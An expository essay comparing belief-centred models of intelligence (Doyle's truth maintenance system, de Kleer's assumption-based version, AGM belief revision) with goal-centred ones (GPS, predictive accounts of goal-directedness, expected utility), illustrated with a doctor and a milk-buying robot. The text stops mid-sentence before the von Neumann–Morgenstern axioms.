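# Truth maintenance systems and goal-oriented systems as rival models of general intelligence

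## Two ways to describe a mind: by its beliefs or by its goals

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Two views of it recur in artificial intelligence and philosophy. On the belief-centred view, the core of intelligence is keeping beliefs consistent and well supported. The model for this view is the truth maintenance system (TMS), a program that records the reasons for each belief and revises beliefs when the reasons change. On the goal-centred view, the core is achieving goals, and beliefs matter because they serve that end. Its model is the goal-oriented system, whose behaviour is organised and best explained by the outcomes it tends to bring about.

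Both descriptions often fit the same stretch of thinking. Suppose a doctor suspects heart failure in a man who is short of breath and has swollen ankles. After a blood test, she holds three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: his heart is failing, heart failure usually raises the level of a certain hormone, and his level is low. She could give up any of them. The laboratory may have mislabeled the sample, so she repeats the test, gets the same result, and rejects heart failure. A urine test then shows that his kidneys are leaking protein, which would explain the swelling and the fluid that makes it hard to breathe. Her beliefs about his illness no longer conflict, and she stops investigating.

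We can also describe the same morning in terms of her goal, which is to make the patient well, instead of the contradictions she removes. She wants him to breathe easily and go home. She orders the hormone test because a failing heart and a leaking kidney need different treatment. She gives him a drug to clear the fluid before she knows the cause, since it helps in either case. She stops testing once no further result would change his treatment.

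Both descriptions fit nearly everything she did, but they differ over an old healed rib fracture on the chest X-ray of a man who says he has never broken a rib. If she is removing contradictions, she still has to reconcile the X-ray with what he says, whereas if she is trying to cure him, she can ignore the fracture, as most doctors would.

### Belief, goal, preference

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that its holder relies on to reason and act. A goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about, and a preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice. Suppose a doctor's goal is to cure a patient, which she either achieves or doesn't. That goal doesn't help her choose between a drug that works slowly and one that works fast but causes weeks of nausea. To choose, she needs a ranking, hers or the patient's, of the outcomes each drug might lead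 to.

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from goals by their *direction of fit*: beliefs are supposed to match the world, and the world is supposed to be made to match goals. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient who needs to lose fluid, and therefore weight. She has recorded his weight as 84 kg on his chart and set a target of 79 kg in his treatment plan. When the scales read 86, she corrects the chart but keeps the target and raises the dose. Leaving the chart at 84 would have been wishful thinking, and changing the target to 86 would have meant giving up on him.

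One number is a belief because she corrects it when it doesn't match the man, and the other is a goal because she tries to change the man instead. Nothing in the numbers themselves shows which is which. This matters a good deal for machines, whose stored values carry no labels, so an observer has to find out whether a machine changes the value or the world when the two disagree.

A second difference is how a reasonable person handles a tie. The philosopher John Pollock separates epistemic cognition, which is about what to believe, from practical cognition, which is about what to do. In *Rational Cognition*, he imagines two equally trustworthy people, one of whom reports that it is raining and the other that it is not. With nothing more to go on, the right response is to hold no belief either way. He contrasts this with the medieval tale of Buridan's ass, which starved halfway between two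 equally good bales of hay because it could not choose. Holding back in that case is absurd, and a rational agent would pick a bale at random and eat. If two diagnoses have equal support and two drugs look equally good, the doctor should stay undecided about the diagnosis but still pick a drug.

Pollock takes the contrast as good evidence that believing and choosing are different kinds of cognition, and it is hard to see how one rule could cover both ties. But he does not think the boundary is sharp. He counts thinking as more epistemic or more practical depending largely on how directly it connects with forming beliefs or with acting. If practical cognition is defined broadly enough, it includes all belief formation, because the point of having beliefs is "presumably" to decide how to act. A defender of the belief-centred view would dispute that assumption.

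### Definitions of general intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the plainest goal-centred definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter, both AI theorists, based it on what they found in common among ten definitions by psychologists and others. These definitions described an individual dealing with an environment and emphasized success, which requires a goal, and learning, which implies that the environment holds surprises. Legg and Hutter then turned their definition into a formula.

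Legg and Hutter also explain why they did not define intelligence in terms of knowledge. In 1921 V. A. C. Henmon had defined it as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and require instead that an agent can use what it knows for some purpose. The library is a fair objection to Henmon but a weak one to the belief-centred view. That view requires a mind to maintain its beliefs as well as store them, whereas a library does nothing when two of its books contradict each other.

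They have a stronger point about agents with no goals at all. They allow that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. This is a good reason to leave goalless agents out of a measure. It may not tell us what intelligence is made of, because a thing can exist even if nobody can measure it.

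Ben Goertzel, who builds general-purpose AI systems, has long used a similar definition. In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, he describes intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. This is just as goal-centred, but it emphasises how complex the goals and environments are, while Legg and Hutter emphasise how many environments an agent can handle. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) formalises a similar idea, measuring success relative to a prior distribution over goals and environments, which is an assumption about which ones the agent is likely to face. This allows for the partly specialised intelligence that people have. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) notes the same real-world emphasis in Goertzel's wording and finds it somewhat lost in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent.

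Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019). In a report with the same title, Wang explains what "insufficient" means. The system has limited processing power and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment and come with time pressure. The tasks and the incoming information can be about anything, so any belief may conflict with the next thing the system learns. Under these conditions, the system can never guarantee that its beliefs are consistent and can only keep revising them to reduce the inconsistency.

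For Wang, a system adapts when it adjusts to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Suppose the doctor's patient dies of a reaction that nothing in the evidence pointed to. Under Wang's definition, the doctor's choice was no less intelligent. Legg and Hutter would count the death as a failure, but only in one of the many cases over which they measure an agent.

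This makes Wang's definition the most belief-centred of the three, but it still depends on the system having tasks. Knowledge and resources can only be insufficient for something, which Wang identifies as the problems the system has to deal with. His own program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), reasons about actions and goals as well as about what is true.

The two camps disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter think such a clause is "either superfluous, or wrong", since a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Wang answers that AIXI basically tries every possibility and picks the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. A reasoner with unlimited memory and time could rework everything from the raw evidence at every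 step, but one with limits has to store its conclusions and repair them when they turn out to be wrong. If limits are part of what intelligence is, the case for treating belief maintenance as central is therefore much stronger.

Crosby and Shevlin urged Wang to give goals more weight. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Crosby and Shevlin, 2020), a reply to Wang's article, describes two kinds of intelligent system that his definition might miss. "Resilient experts" have so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that they hardly ever run short. One example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of its own movements. "Fragile geniuses" do one impressive thing and cope badly with everything else, like a composer who writes superb symphonies but cannot reliably feed himself. Crosby and Shevlin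 want success at complex tasks to count for more in the definition, while keeping insufficiency as its main theme.

Neither case is decisive. Wang's assumption concerns a system's whole situation, so it can still apply to a bee that has all it needs to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin concede this and rely instead on an imagined creature that has all it needs in every domain. No known procedure produces great symphonies, so a defender of Wang could say that composers, too, work with insufficient knowledge.

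The purest belief-side definition equates intelligence with the ability to predict. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares it with five rivals and finds it fruitful and simple but unable to explain action. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under this definition. A weather-forecasting system counts as intelligent too. Chen therefore redefines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately *and to benefit* from the prediction. The forecasting system is a stronger objection to the original definition than the umbrella example, because few people would call the system generally intelligent even if its predictions were excellent. The person without an umbrella may simply not mind the rain, in which case the two people differ in preferences, not intelligence.

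Weaver's PhD thesis, *Open Ended Intelligence*, offers a definition that fits neither description. Goertzel thinks it gets closer to the crux of general intelligence than Hutter's work does. He summarizes open-ended intelligence as roughly a system's ability to keep existing as a distinct individual while also growing into something beyond its present self. Any other goals the system adopts tend eventually to serve one of these two aims.

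### Three things "core" can mean

None of these definitions specifies what goes on inside an intelligent system. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but they decline to list which capacities it requires and say that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. So a person could accept their goal-centred definition and still hold that agents succeed mostly by maintaining their beliefs. Whether that would make belief maintenance the core of intelligence depends on what "core" means, and it can mean at least three things.

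A doctor's skill shows how much the two descriptions can differ. Most of her daily work draws on remembered facts about common diseases. To deal with an illness she has never seen, she relies on something else, perhaps her ability to form and test a new hypothesis. If someone asked why she has the facts and tests the hypotheses, a natural answer would be that she wants her patients to get well.

Whether beliefs or goals contribute more to a mind's performance is a question about quantity, which measurement could in principle settle. A better test than removing each part is to improve each a little and compare the gains. Removal shows only that both are necessary. A doctor who lacked either medical beliefs or an interest in curing people would cure nobody, so removing one or the other wouldn't show which contributes more.

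A part of a system can handle little of each task and still explain why the system copes with so many kinds of problem. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares an intelligent core to a pair of hands. For any given job someone can build a tool that beats bare hands, but no set of tools replaces the hands that use them. The core chooses a tool, monitors it, checks the result, and does the job itself when no tool fits. Wang adds that we should judge a system's intelligence by what it can learn to do, not by what it can already do. To find which part explains a system's generality, we can give the system unfamiliar problems and see which part is still useful. Belief revision looks like a strong candidate, since the doctor could use the same habits of checking and discarding beliefs to repair a car, but she could also use her ability to take up a new goal and work out the steps towards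 it.

The core of a mind could be the part from which the others can be derived. Wang hopes to find a few essential features of intelligence that imply many of the rest. His own system, NARS, has no separate mechanisms for attention or forgetting, and he reports that both result from how it shares limited resources among its tasks. Identifying such a core requires an argument more than a measurement, one that starts with a single part and shows that the others must follow. The goal-centred side must show that wanting an outcome requires accurate beliefs, and it will need the extra premise that the agent does not already know its surroundings. The belief-centred side must show that keeping beliefs in order leads to wanting something. It can't do this by pointing out how much of a mind's effort goes into its beliefs, because workload is not evidence that goals follow from beliefs.

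## How a truth maintenance system works

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is one part of a larger program. The rest of the program, called the problem solver, draws conclusions, sends each one to the TMS along with the reason for it, and decides what to do next. Jon Doyle described an early and influential TMS in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT and published the work in 1979. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) judged that the thesis's lasting idea was an independent module for beliefs, not any particular mechanism inside it.

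Researchers wanted such a module because programs that search for solutions waste a lot of work. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, imagines a program that has accepted a hundred statements in turn and finds a contradiction when it adds the next. The simplest remedy is to retract the most recent statement, try again, retract the one before it, and so on. If the third statement is at fault, the program retracts ninety-seven others first. A program that had recorded which statements led to the contradiction could go straight to the third. Stallman and Sussman used this method, called dependency-directed backtracking, in a 1977 program for analysing electrical circuits.

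A truth maintenance system can avoid a lot of computation. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) describes a puzzle he admits is artificial. Three unknowns can each be 0 or 1, every value requires computing an enormous factorial, and certain pairs of results must differ. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 factorials. Undoing the latest choice first takes 14, but eight of those are unnecessary because they repeat earlier work or result from changing a choice unrelated to the contradiction.

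### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's TMS has a *node* for each statement or rule that the problem solver might believe. A node is IN when the system has a valid reason for it and OUT when it doesn't. OUT does not mean false. If there is no evidence about the date, "it is a holiday" and "it is not a holiday" are both OUT.

The reasons are called *justifications*. Each one supports a single node and has two lists of other nodes, an IN-list and an OUT-list. It is valid when every node on its IN-list is IN and every node on its OUT-list is OUT. A node needs only one valid justification to be IN, provided the support isn't circular.

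Suppose a household robot is on its way to buy milk. Its problem solver has given the TMS two justifications:

| Node | IN-list | OUT-list |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is open | (empty) | It is a holiday |
| I can buy milk | The shop is open | (empty) |

Nothing supports "it is a holiday", so that node is OUT. This makes the justification for "the shop is open" valid, so the TMS marks that node IN. It then follows the link from that node to "I can buy milk" and marks the second node IN as well.

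"The shop is open" is an *assumption* in Doyle's sense, because its support depends on some other node being OUT. "I can buy milk" is an ordinary deduction. A justification with two empty lists is always valid, and the node it supports is a *premise*.

Assumptions make the reasoning *non-monotonic*, which means that new information can remove conclusions. In standard logic, by contrast, adding axioms never invalidates a proof. If the robot hears on the radio that it is a holiday, the justification for "the shop is open" stops being valid. The TMS marks that node OUT, and therefore marks "I can buy milk" OUT as well. If the milk node had a second justification, such as a neighbour who sells milk, it would stay IN.

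### The locked door

Suppose the robot hears nothing on the radio, reaches the shop and finds the door locked. The problem solver adds "the door is locked" as a premise. It also has to record in the TMS that an open shop can't have a locked door, which it does by creating a node marked as a contradiction, with "the shop is open" and "the door is locked" on its IN-list.

The TMS could not have detected the conflict on its own, because it has no access to what the nodes mean. Doyle (1992) complains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that many discussions wrongly describe his system as maintaining the consistency of beliefs. Its basic operations only keep the nodes in line with their justifications. If the problem solver had not declared the conflict, "the shop is open" and "the door is locked" could both have stayed IN indefinitely.

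When a contradiction node comes IN, a separate procedure called the backtracker starts (Doyle, 1978, *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*). It traces the support for the contradiction backwards and collects every assumption it finds. The only assumption here is "the shop is open", since the locked door is a premise. The backtracker then creates a node called a *nogood*, which records that this assumption leads to a contradiction given the locked door. It uses the nogood to justify a node on the assumption's OUT-list. The only node there is "it is a holiday", which therefore comes IN, and the TMS relabels everything that depends on it.

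| Node | Before the robot tries the door | When it finds the door locked | After backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a holiday | OUT | OUT | IN |
| The shop is open | IN | IN | OUT |
| I can buy milk | IN | IN | OUT |
| The door is locked | OUT | IN | IN |
| Contradiction | OUT | IN | OUT |

The change is reversible. If the shopkeeper arrives and unlocks the door, the problem solver withdraws the premise. "It is a holiday" then loses its only support and goes OUT, and the other two nodes come back IN. The problem solver doesn't have to work out again that an open shop means milk, because the TMS has kept that justification.

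A contradiction often rests on several assumptions. Suppose the robot had used a sensor reading, and the assumption that its sensor works, to conclude that the door was locked. The backtracker could then retract either that assumption or "the shop is open". If it retracted "the shop is open", its reason for believing "it is a holiday" would include the assumption that the sensor works. If evidence later showed that the sensor was faulty, the system would also withdraw "it is a holiday".

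### Consistent and false

In fact it is an ordinary Tuesday and the shopkeeper is ill. The robot's beliefs no longer contradict each other, but it now has a false belief it didn't have before. It was right to stop believing that the shop was open, but wrong to accept the only alternative the programmer had listed.

A more careful programmer could put "the shopkeeper is ill" on the OUT-list as well. In Doyle's 1978 version the backtracker would then justify one of the two explanations on condition that the other stayed OUT. If it picked the holiday, the robot would still be wrong, but a note on the door about the illness would correct it. "The shopkeeper is ill" would come IN, "it is a holiday" would go OUT, and the robot would still believe that the shop was closed. This is an improvement, but it only covers explanations that someone thought of in advance, and the programmer may not have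 listed others, such as the shopkeeper oversleeping.

The system could also go wrong if a premise is false. Perhaps the door is only stuck. Doyle says that the backtracker treats every inconsistency as the result of an assumption, and he calls the consistency it restores "(apparent)". It never removes a premise, so it does not resolve a contradiction that rests only on premises and ordinary deductions. The doctor suspected a mislabeled blood sample and repeated the test. This system can question the laboratory result in that way only if its programmer has recorded the result as open to doubt.

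A contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false, but not which one. Shapiro notes that no truth maintenance system can guarantee the truth of any statement it contains, so some researchers prefer the term "belief revision". Doyle (1983) came to call his programs reason maintenance systems, "a less deceptive name".

### Three loops

So far the TMS has had only one way to label its nodes. When justifications form loops, there may be several ways or none. To see why, we need the exact conditions that a labelling must meet, which Doyle gives in terms of sets. Let *N* be the set of nodes that are IN, and write a justification as (*I*, *O*, *c*), where *I* is its IN-list, *O* is its OUT-list and *c* is the node it supports. A labelling is legal if it meets two conditions:

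- If *I* ⊆ *N* and *O* ∩ *N* = ∅, then *c* ∈ *N*. In words, every node with a valid justification is IN.
- Each node in *N* is the end of a finite chain of valid justifications, in which every node on an IN-list appears earlier in the chain than the node it supports.

The second condition is *well-founded support*. Suppose "there are customers inside" is the only reason for "the shop is open", and "the shop is open" is the only reason for "there are customers inside". The first condition allows both to be IN, because both justifications are then valid. But no chain can start, since each node needs the other to come before it. The only legal labelling therefore has both OUT. The shop may well be open with customers inside, but the robot has no reason to think so.

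Now suppose that Anna minds the shop unless Ben does, and Ben minds it unless Anna does. Each node has the other on its OUT-list. There are two legal labellings, Anna IN and Ben OUT or the reverse, and the justifications favour neither. According to Doyle, his program was designed to pick a labelling that changes as little as possible from the current one, but it only approximated this because the exact calculation is slow. The labelling it picks can therefore depend on the previous one. Doyle later proposed that preferences should guide such choices.

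The worst case is a node that has itself on its OUT-list and no other support. Labelling it OUT makes its justification valid, which requires it to be IN, and labelling it IN makes the justification invalid, which requires it to be OUT, so no legal labelling exists. The same problem can arise from several justifications that each look harmless. Suppose Anna minds the shop unless Ben does, Ben does unless Carla does, and Carla does unless Anna does. If Anna is IN, Carla must be OUT, so Ben must be IN, so Anna must be OUT. Starting with Anna OUT also leads to a contradiction. De Kleer warns that loops with an odd number of these "unless" steps can make the program run forever, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

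This also explains why the backtracker needs a nogood. If it used the contradiction itself as the reason for believing "it is a holiday", the system would conclude that the shop was closed, which would remove the contradiction and with it the reason for the belief. The nogood avoids this loop because it records only that an open shop would lead to a contradiction, which remains true after the contradiction has gone.

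Checking whether a labelling is legal is quick, but finding a legal one can be very slow. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. We can show why by using the same loops to encode a standard NP-complete puzzle, which asks for a true or false value for each of many letters, under conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". For each letter, we create the nodes "true" and "false", each of which holds unless the other does. With fifty letters, this allows 2<sup>50</sup> combinations. For each condition, we add a node that has itself on its OUT-list and, on its IN-list, the values that would break the condition (here *x* false, *y* false and *z* true). Any combination that breaks a condition now sets off a loop with no legal labelling. The network therefore has a legal labelling exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding a labelling is at least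 as hard as solving the puzzle.

The OUT-lists cause the difficulty. Without them there is always exactly one legal labelling, and a program can find it by working forward from the premises. McAllester describes a related method for systems without defaults. If each constraint is a simple "or" statement, the method's running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the constraints. However, it misses some conclusions because it applies one constraint at a time. Suppose the shop is shut if it is a holiday and also shut if it isn't. The shop must be shut, but the method can't derive this unless it has already determined whether it is a holiday.

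### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Doyle's system considers one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This did not suit de Kleer, who wanted to find faults in electronic circuits. A program that does this assumes that each component works, predicts the voltages and compares them with measurements. If a prediction is wrong, at least one of the components it depends on must be faulty. To find out which, the program has to compare several possible faults, which require contradictory assumptions. In Doyle's system, it had to switch to a different set of beliefs to examine each one, and switching was awkward.

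De Kleer's assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, records the sets of assumptions under which each node holds. He calls a set of assumptions an *environment*, and the list of environments attached to a node its *label*. An environment that leads to a contradiction is a *nogood*. The solver no longer has to choose a single state of belief, and can check whether a node holds in any given environment.

Suppose our robot is considering three assumptions:

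- *A*: the shop is open.
- *B*: the shop has milk.
- *C*: it is a holiday, so the neighbour is at home and will give the robot milk.

Let *p* be "I can get milk", which follows from *A* and *B* together or from *C* alone. The shop closes on holidays, so *A* and *C* conflict, and {*A*, *C*} is a nogood. Let *q* be "I can get milk and a newspaper". Only the shop sells newspapers, so *q* follows from *p* and *A*.

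The label of *p* contains two environments, {*A*, *B*} and {*C*}. To find the label of *q*, the ATMS combines each environment of *p* with the only environment of *A*, {*A*}. Combining {*A*, *B*} with {*A*} gives {*A*, *B*}. Combining {*C*} with {*A*} gives {*A*, *C*}, which is a nogood, so the ATMS discards it. The label of *q* therefore contains only {*A*, *B*}.

De Kleer requires every label to have four properties. It must be *sound*, so that the node follows from each listed environment, and *consistent*, so that no listed environment contains a nogood. It must also be *complete*, so that every consistent environment that supports the node contains a listed one, and *minimal*, so that no listed environment contains another. If the robot also assumes that it is raining, it can still get milk in the environment {*A*, *B*, rain}, but the ATMS leaves this environment out of the label because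 it contains {*A*, *B*}, which is already listed.

Now the robot finds the door locked. This rules out *A* by itself, so {*A*} becomes a nogood and every environment containing *A* is removed. The label of *p* shrinks to {*C*}, and *q* has no environments left. The robot can get milk if it is a holiday, but it can't get a newspaper under any of these assumptions. Unlike Doyle's backtracker, the ATMS does not conclude that it *is* a holiday. It makes no mistake about the ill shopkeeper because it hasn't selected an explanation, but the robot still has to decide whether to go and ask the neighbour.

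This version needs no special check for circular support. If two nodes support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both labels stay empty. If one later gains an environment from elsewhere, that environment passes to the other node and back to the first, where it changes nothing, so the process stops. The basic ATMS has no OUT-lists, so the "unless" loops can't arise. The system represents the choice between Anna and Ben as two conflicting assumptions and keeps both.

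Keeping every possibility can take a lot of computing resources. Each assumption is either in an environment or not, so *n* assumptions allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments. Our three assumptions allow eight, from the empty set to {*A*, *B*, *C*}. The original nogood rules out {*A*, *C*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}, which leaves six. With a thousand assumptions, the number of environments has 302 digits.

De Kleer nevertheless considers his system practical with a thousand assumptions. It never lists the environments one by one, and a nogood containing two assumptions rules out a quarter of them at once, however many assumptions there are. In his view, it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider all 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments unless the problem has that many solutions or takes that much work to set up.

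McAllester warns that even for simple rules without loops, the ATMS can take exponential time and memory to answer one question, and that such cases are easy to produce. Suppose a meal needs twenty ingredients and either of two shops might have each one. This gives only forty assumptions, but "I can cook the meal" has 2<sup>20</sup> minimal environments, or just over a million. That is far fewer than 2<sup>40</sup>, so it doesn't contradict de Kleer, but the label is far too long to be useful. McAllester attributes the system's popularity to some applications where labels stay small and looking up an answer is faster than working it out again.

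### Belief revision without recorded reasons

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a theory of belief change that keeps no record of reasons. It is usually called the AGM theory, after their initials. It represents what an agent believes as a set of statements *K*, which in the main version contains everything that follows logically from its members. There are three ways to change it. *Expansion*, *K* + *α*, adds a statement *α* and its consequences, even if the result is inconsistent. *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *α*, removes *α*. *Revision*, *K* \* *α*, adds *α* and makes whatever other changes are needed to keep the result consistent. We can define revision using the other two:

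*K* \* *α* = (*K* ÷ ¬*α*) + *α*

To accept *α*, the agent first gives up its belief in not-*α* and then adds *α*. When the robot finds the door locked, it must stop believing that the door is unlocked. In an AGM version of the story, that belief follows from three others: it is not a holiday, the shop is open if it is not a holiday, and the door is unlocked if the shop is open. The robot must therefore give up at least one of these three. The AGM rules require it to give up as little as possible, but that requirement rarely determines which one.

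Gärdenfors decides which beliefs to give up using *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of statements by how valuable they are to keep. The ranking has to respect logic. For example, if *α* implies *β*, then *β* must rank at least as high as *α*, because the agent can't give up *β* without giving up *α* too. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that revising beliefs by such rankings is equivalent to following the AGM rules.

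Suppose "it is not a holiday" ranks lowest of the three beliefs. The robot gives it up, keeps the two rules, adds the locked door and can deduce that it is a holiday. Doyle's backtracker reached the same false conclusion. If "the shop is open if it is not a holiday" ranks lowest instead, the robot correctly concludes that the shop is closed on an ordinary day. Both revisions are consistent and follow the theory's rules. The ranking determines which one the robot makes, and the theory includes no account of where a good ranking would come from.

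The two approaches also differ in how they treat conclusions that lose their support. In Doyle's system, "I can buy milk" goes OUT when "the shop is open" does, because that was its only reason. The AGM rules don't require the robot to give up "I can buy milk", because it is consistent with the shop being closed and nothing records that the robot inferred it from the shop being open. Whether the belief survives depends on the ranking. Philosophers call Doyle's approach a *foundations* theory because it requires beliefs to have reasons, and the AGM approach a *coherence* theory because it only requires them to fit together.

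Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman both preferred coherence. They pointed out that people rarely remember why they came to believe something. Gärdenfors added that storing all the reasons takes a lot of resources and is unnecessary, since one can sometimes recover them from the entrenchment ranking. Doyle replied that any ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to keep up to date as the reasons themselves. This is a good answer to the point about resources, but it doesn't address the one about memory, because a theory of human belief has to explain how people manage after they have forgotten their reasons.

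Doyle also argued that the two approaches are closer than their supporters think. Adding a premise to a TMS corresponds to expansion, removing all the justifications for a node corresponds to contraction, and the backtracker carries out revision. To choose which assumption to retract, the backtracker sorts the assumptions by how they depend on one another, which Doyle compared to calculating an entrenchment ranking.

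In practice, TMSs remained weak at choosing which belief to give up. Shapiro reported that SNeBR, a system he had developed with João Martins, showed its user the beliefs that might be at fault and let the user choose. A related system, SNePSwD, could choose automatically when the user had ranked the beliefs by importance. Shapiro knew of no working TMS that chose the belief whose removal would require removing the fewest others, although the AGM principle of minimal loss suggests doing so.

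### What the problem solver has to do

The problem solver also chooses which conclusions to draw. In our example, the solver worked out that an open shop meant milk, and the TMS only stored the result. If we replaced "the shop is open" with "node 17" and "I can buy milk" with "node 18", the TMS would label them the same way. Doyle notes that nodes can stand for desires or procedures, since their meaning has no effect on how the system works. The TMS therefore treats beliefs and goals alike, although they differ in whether a system changes the value or the world when the two disagree.

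Some earlier designs also used consistency to direct the search, letting the program work on only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer rejected this, writing that "Consistency is a poor method for achieving control." Two conflicting possibilities may both be worth exploring, and a consistent set of beliefs usually has far more consequences than anyone needs. He let the problem solver choose what to examine next, and described problem solving as adding justifications and changing beliefs until some goal is satisfied.

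Anyone who treats the TMS as a model of a whole mind must therefore explain which part of the mind acts as the problem solver. The TMS did not send the robot for milk or make it try the door. Once "it is a holiday" is IN, the robot could go home, look for another shop or check a calendar, and the TMS has no mechanism for choosing among these actions. Checking the calendar would show that the belief is false, but the robot's beliefs are already consistent, so the backtracker does not start.

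## What makes a system goal-oriented

The robot went out for milk because some part of it other than the TMS had a goal. "Goal" can mean three things here. A *stored goal* is a description of an outcome that the system stores and uses to choose its actions. A *predictive goal* is an outcome that helps an observer predict what the system will do. A *purpose* is the outcome for which someone built the system, or for which natural selection favoured it. Getting milk could be all three for the robot, but an outcome often fits only one or two of these definitions.

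### A goal written into a program

The General Problem Solver (GPS) stored goals. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed it to imitate college students who thought aloud while solving logic problems, and described it in the magazine Computers and Automation in 1959. A user gave GPS a starting object, a target object and a set of operators that turned one object into another. In chess, the objects would be positions and the operators legal moves.

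GPS uses *means-ends analysis*. It finds a difference between the current object and the target, looks up an operator that affects that kind of difference, and applies it. If the operator doesn't fit the current object, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object so that it does. Newell, Shaw and Simon compare this to a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

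In one of their logic problems, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

| Current expression | Difference from the target | Operator applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | The two main parts are in the wrong order | Swap the parts of an "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if" instead of "or" | Rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the parts of an "or" |
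| (Q or P) and R | None | |

At the second step, GPS first tried a different rule, which didn't fit an "if" expression. To make it fit, GPS would have had to remove a difference that was no easier to remove than the original one, so it rejected that subgoal and tried the next rule.

In the General Problem Solver (GPS), the starting expression and the target are both strings of symbols in memory. The target is a goal because GPS rewrites the starting expression to match it, much as a weight of 79 kg is a goal when a doctor tries to bring her patient's weight down to it. The same method worked on other subjects once GPS had their rules. For example, GPS proved a trigonometric identity using 33 goals and subgoals. The user always supplied the main goal, and GPS generated only the subgoals.

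### A goal that predicts behaviour

A system can also act as if it had a goal when nobody can find one written inside it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table now loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when we say an agent has a goal, we are predicting what it will do in new situations.

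Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by treating it as pursuing outcomes. It *is* goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour also models it as pursuing outcomes. Whether a system seems goal-directed therefore depends on what the observer knows. Shah replied that many of his relatives can best predict a laptop by imagining that it has goals. Using the shortest program avoids this problem, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount, though that amount could decide the result for a very simple system.

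### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

A thermostat stores a very simple goal, the temperature setting it compares with its sensor reading. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour well until someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor. The thermostat then turns off the heating and the room gets cold. "It turns on the heating when the sensor reads below 20" is just as simple and correctly predicts this case, so the thermostat does badly on Fernandez's test. Its purpose is still to keep people comfortable, even when it is broken.

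A typical chess program stores a test for checkmate and a way of scoring positions. Fernandez points out that we could predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but that it is usually easier to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. This works only for chess. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

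People form intentions and plan around them, as the parent with the broken car does, but Shah doubts that the brain uses a built-in goal to choose actions. Predictive goals describe people much better. If we know that a doctor wants to cure her patient, we can guess that she will read about a disease she has never seen. Purpose is a poor guide to what people do, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many of us use contraception.

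One commenter on Fernandez's essay noted that even a bottle cap achieves its purpose of keeping the drink in. Achieving a purpose is therefore too broad a criterion for intelligence. If we define a goal-oriented system by the outcomes that best explain its behaviour, we are mainly talking about predictive goals, and a system can be more or less goal-oriented.

### Expected utility

To compare a good chance of milk with a smaller chance of milk and a newspaper, the robot needs more than a ranking of the outcomes. It needs a number for each one, called its *utility*. It can then work out the expected utility of each action *a*:

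EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the robot does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose milk and a newspaper together have a utility of 10, milk alone 8 and nothing 0. If the shop has a 60% chance of being open, going there has an expected utility of 6. If the neighbour has a 90% chance of being at home with milk, going there has an expected utility of 7.2, so the robot should try the neighbour. It should switch to the shop if the shop's chance of being open rises above 72%. The probabilities come from the robot's beliefs and the utilities from its preferences, and a change in either can change what it does.

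John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences fit this formula. They considered preferences over *lotteries*, which give each outcome some probability. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists their four axioms:

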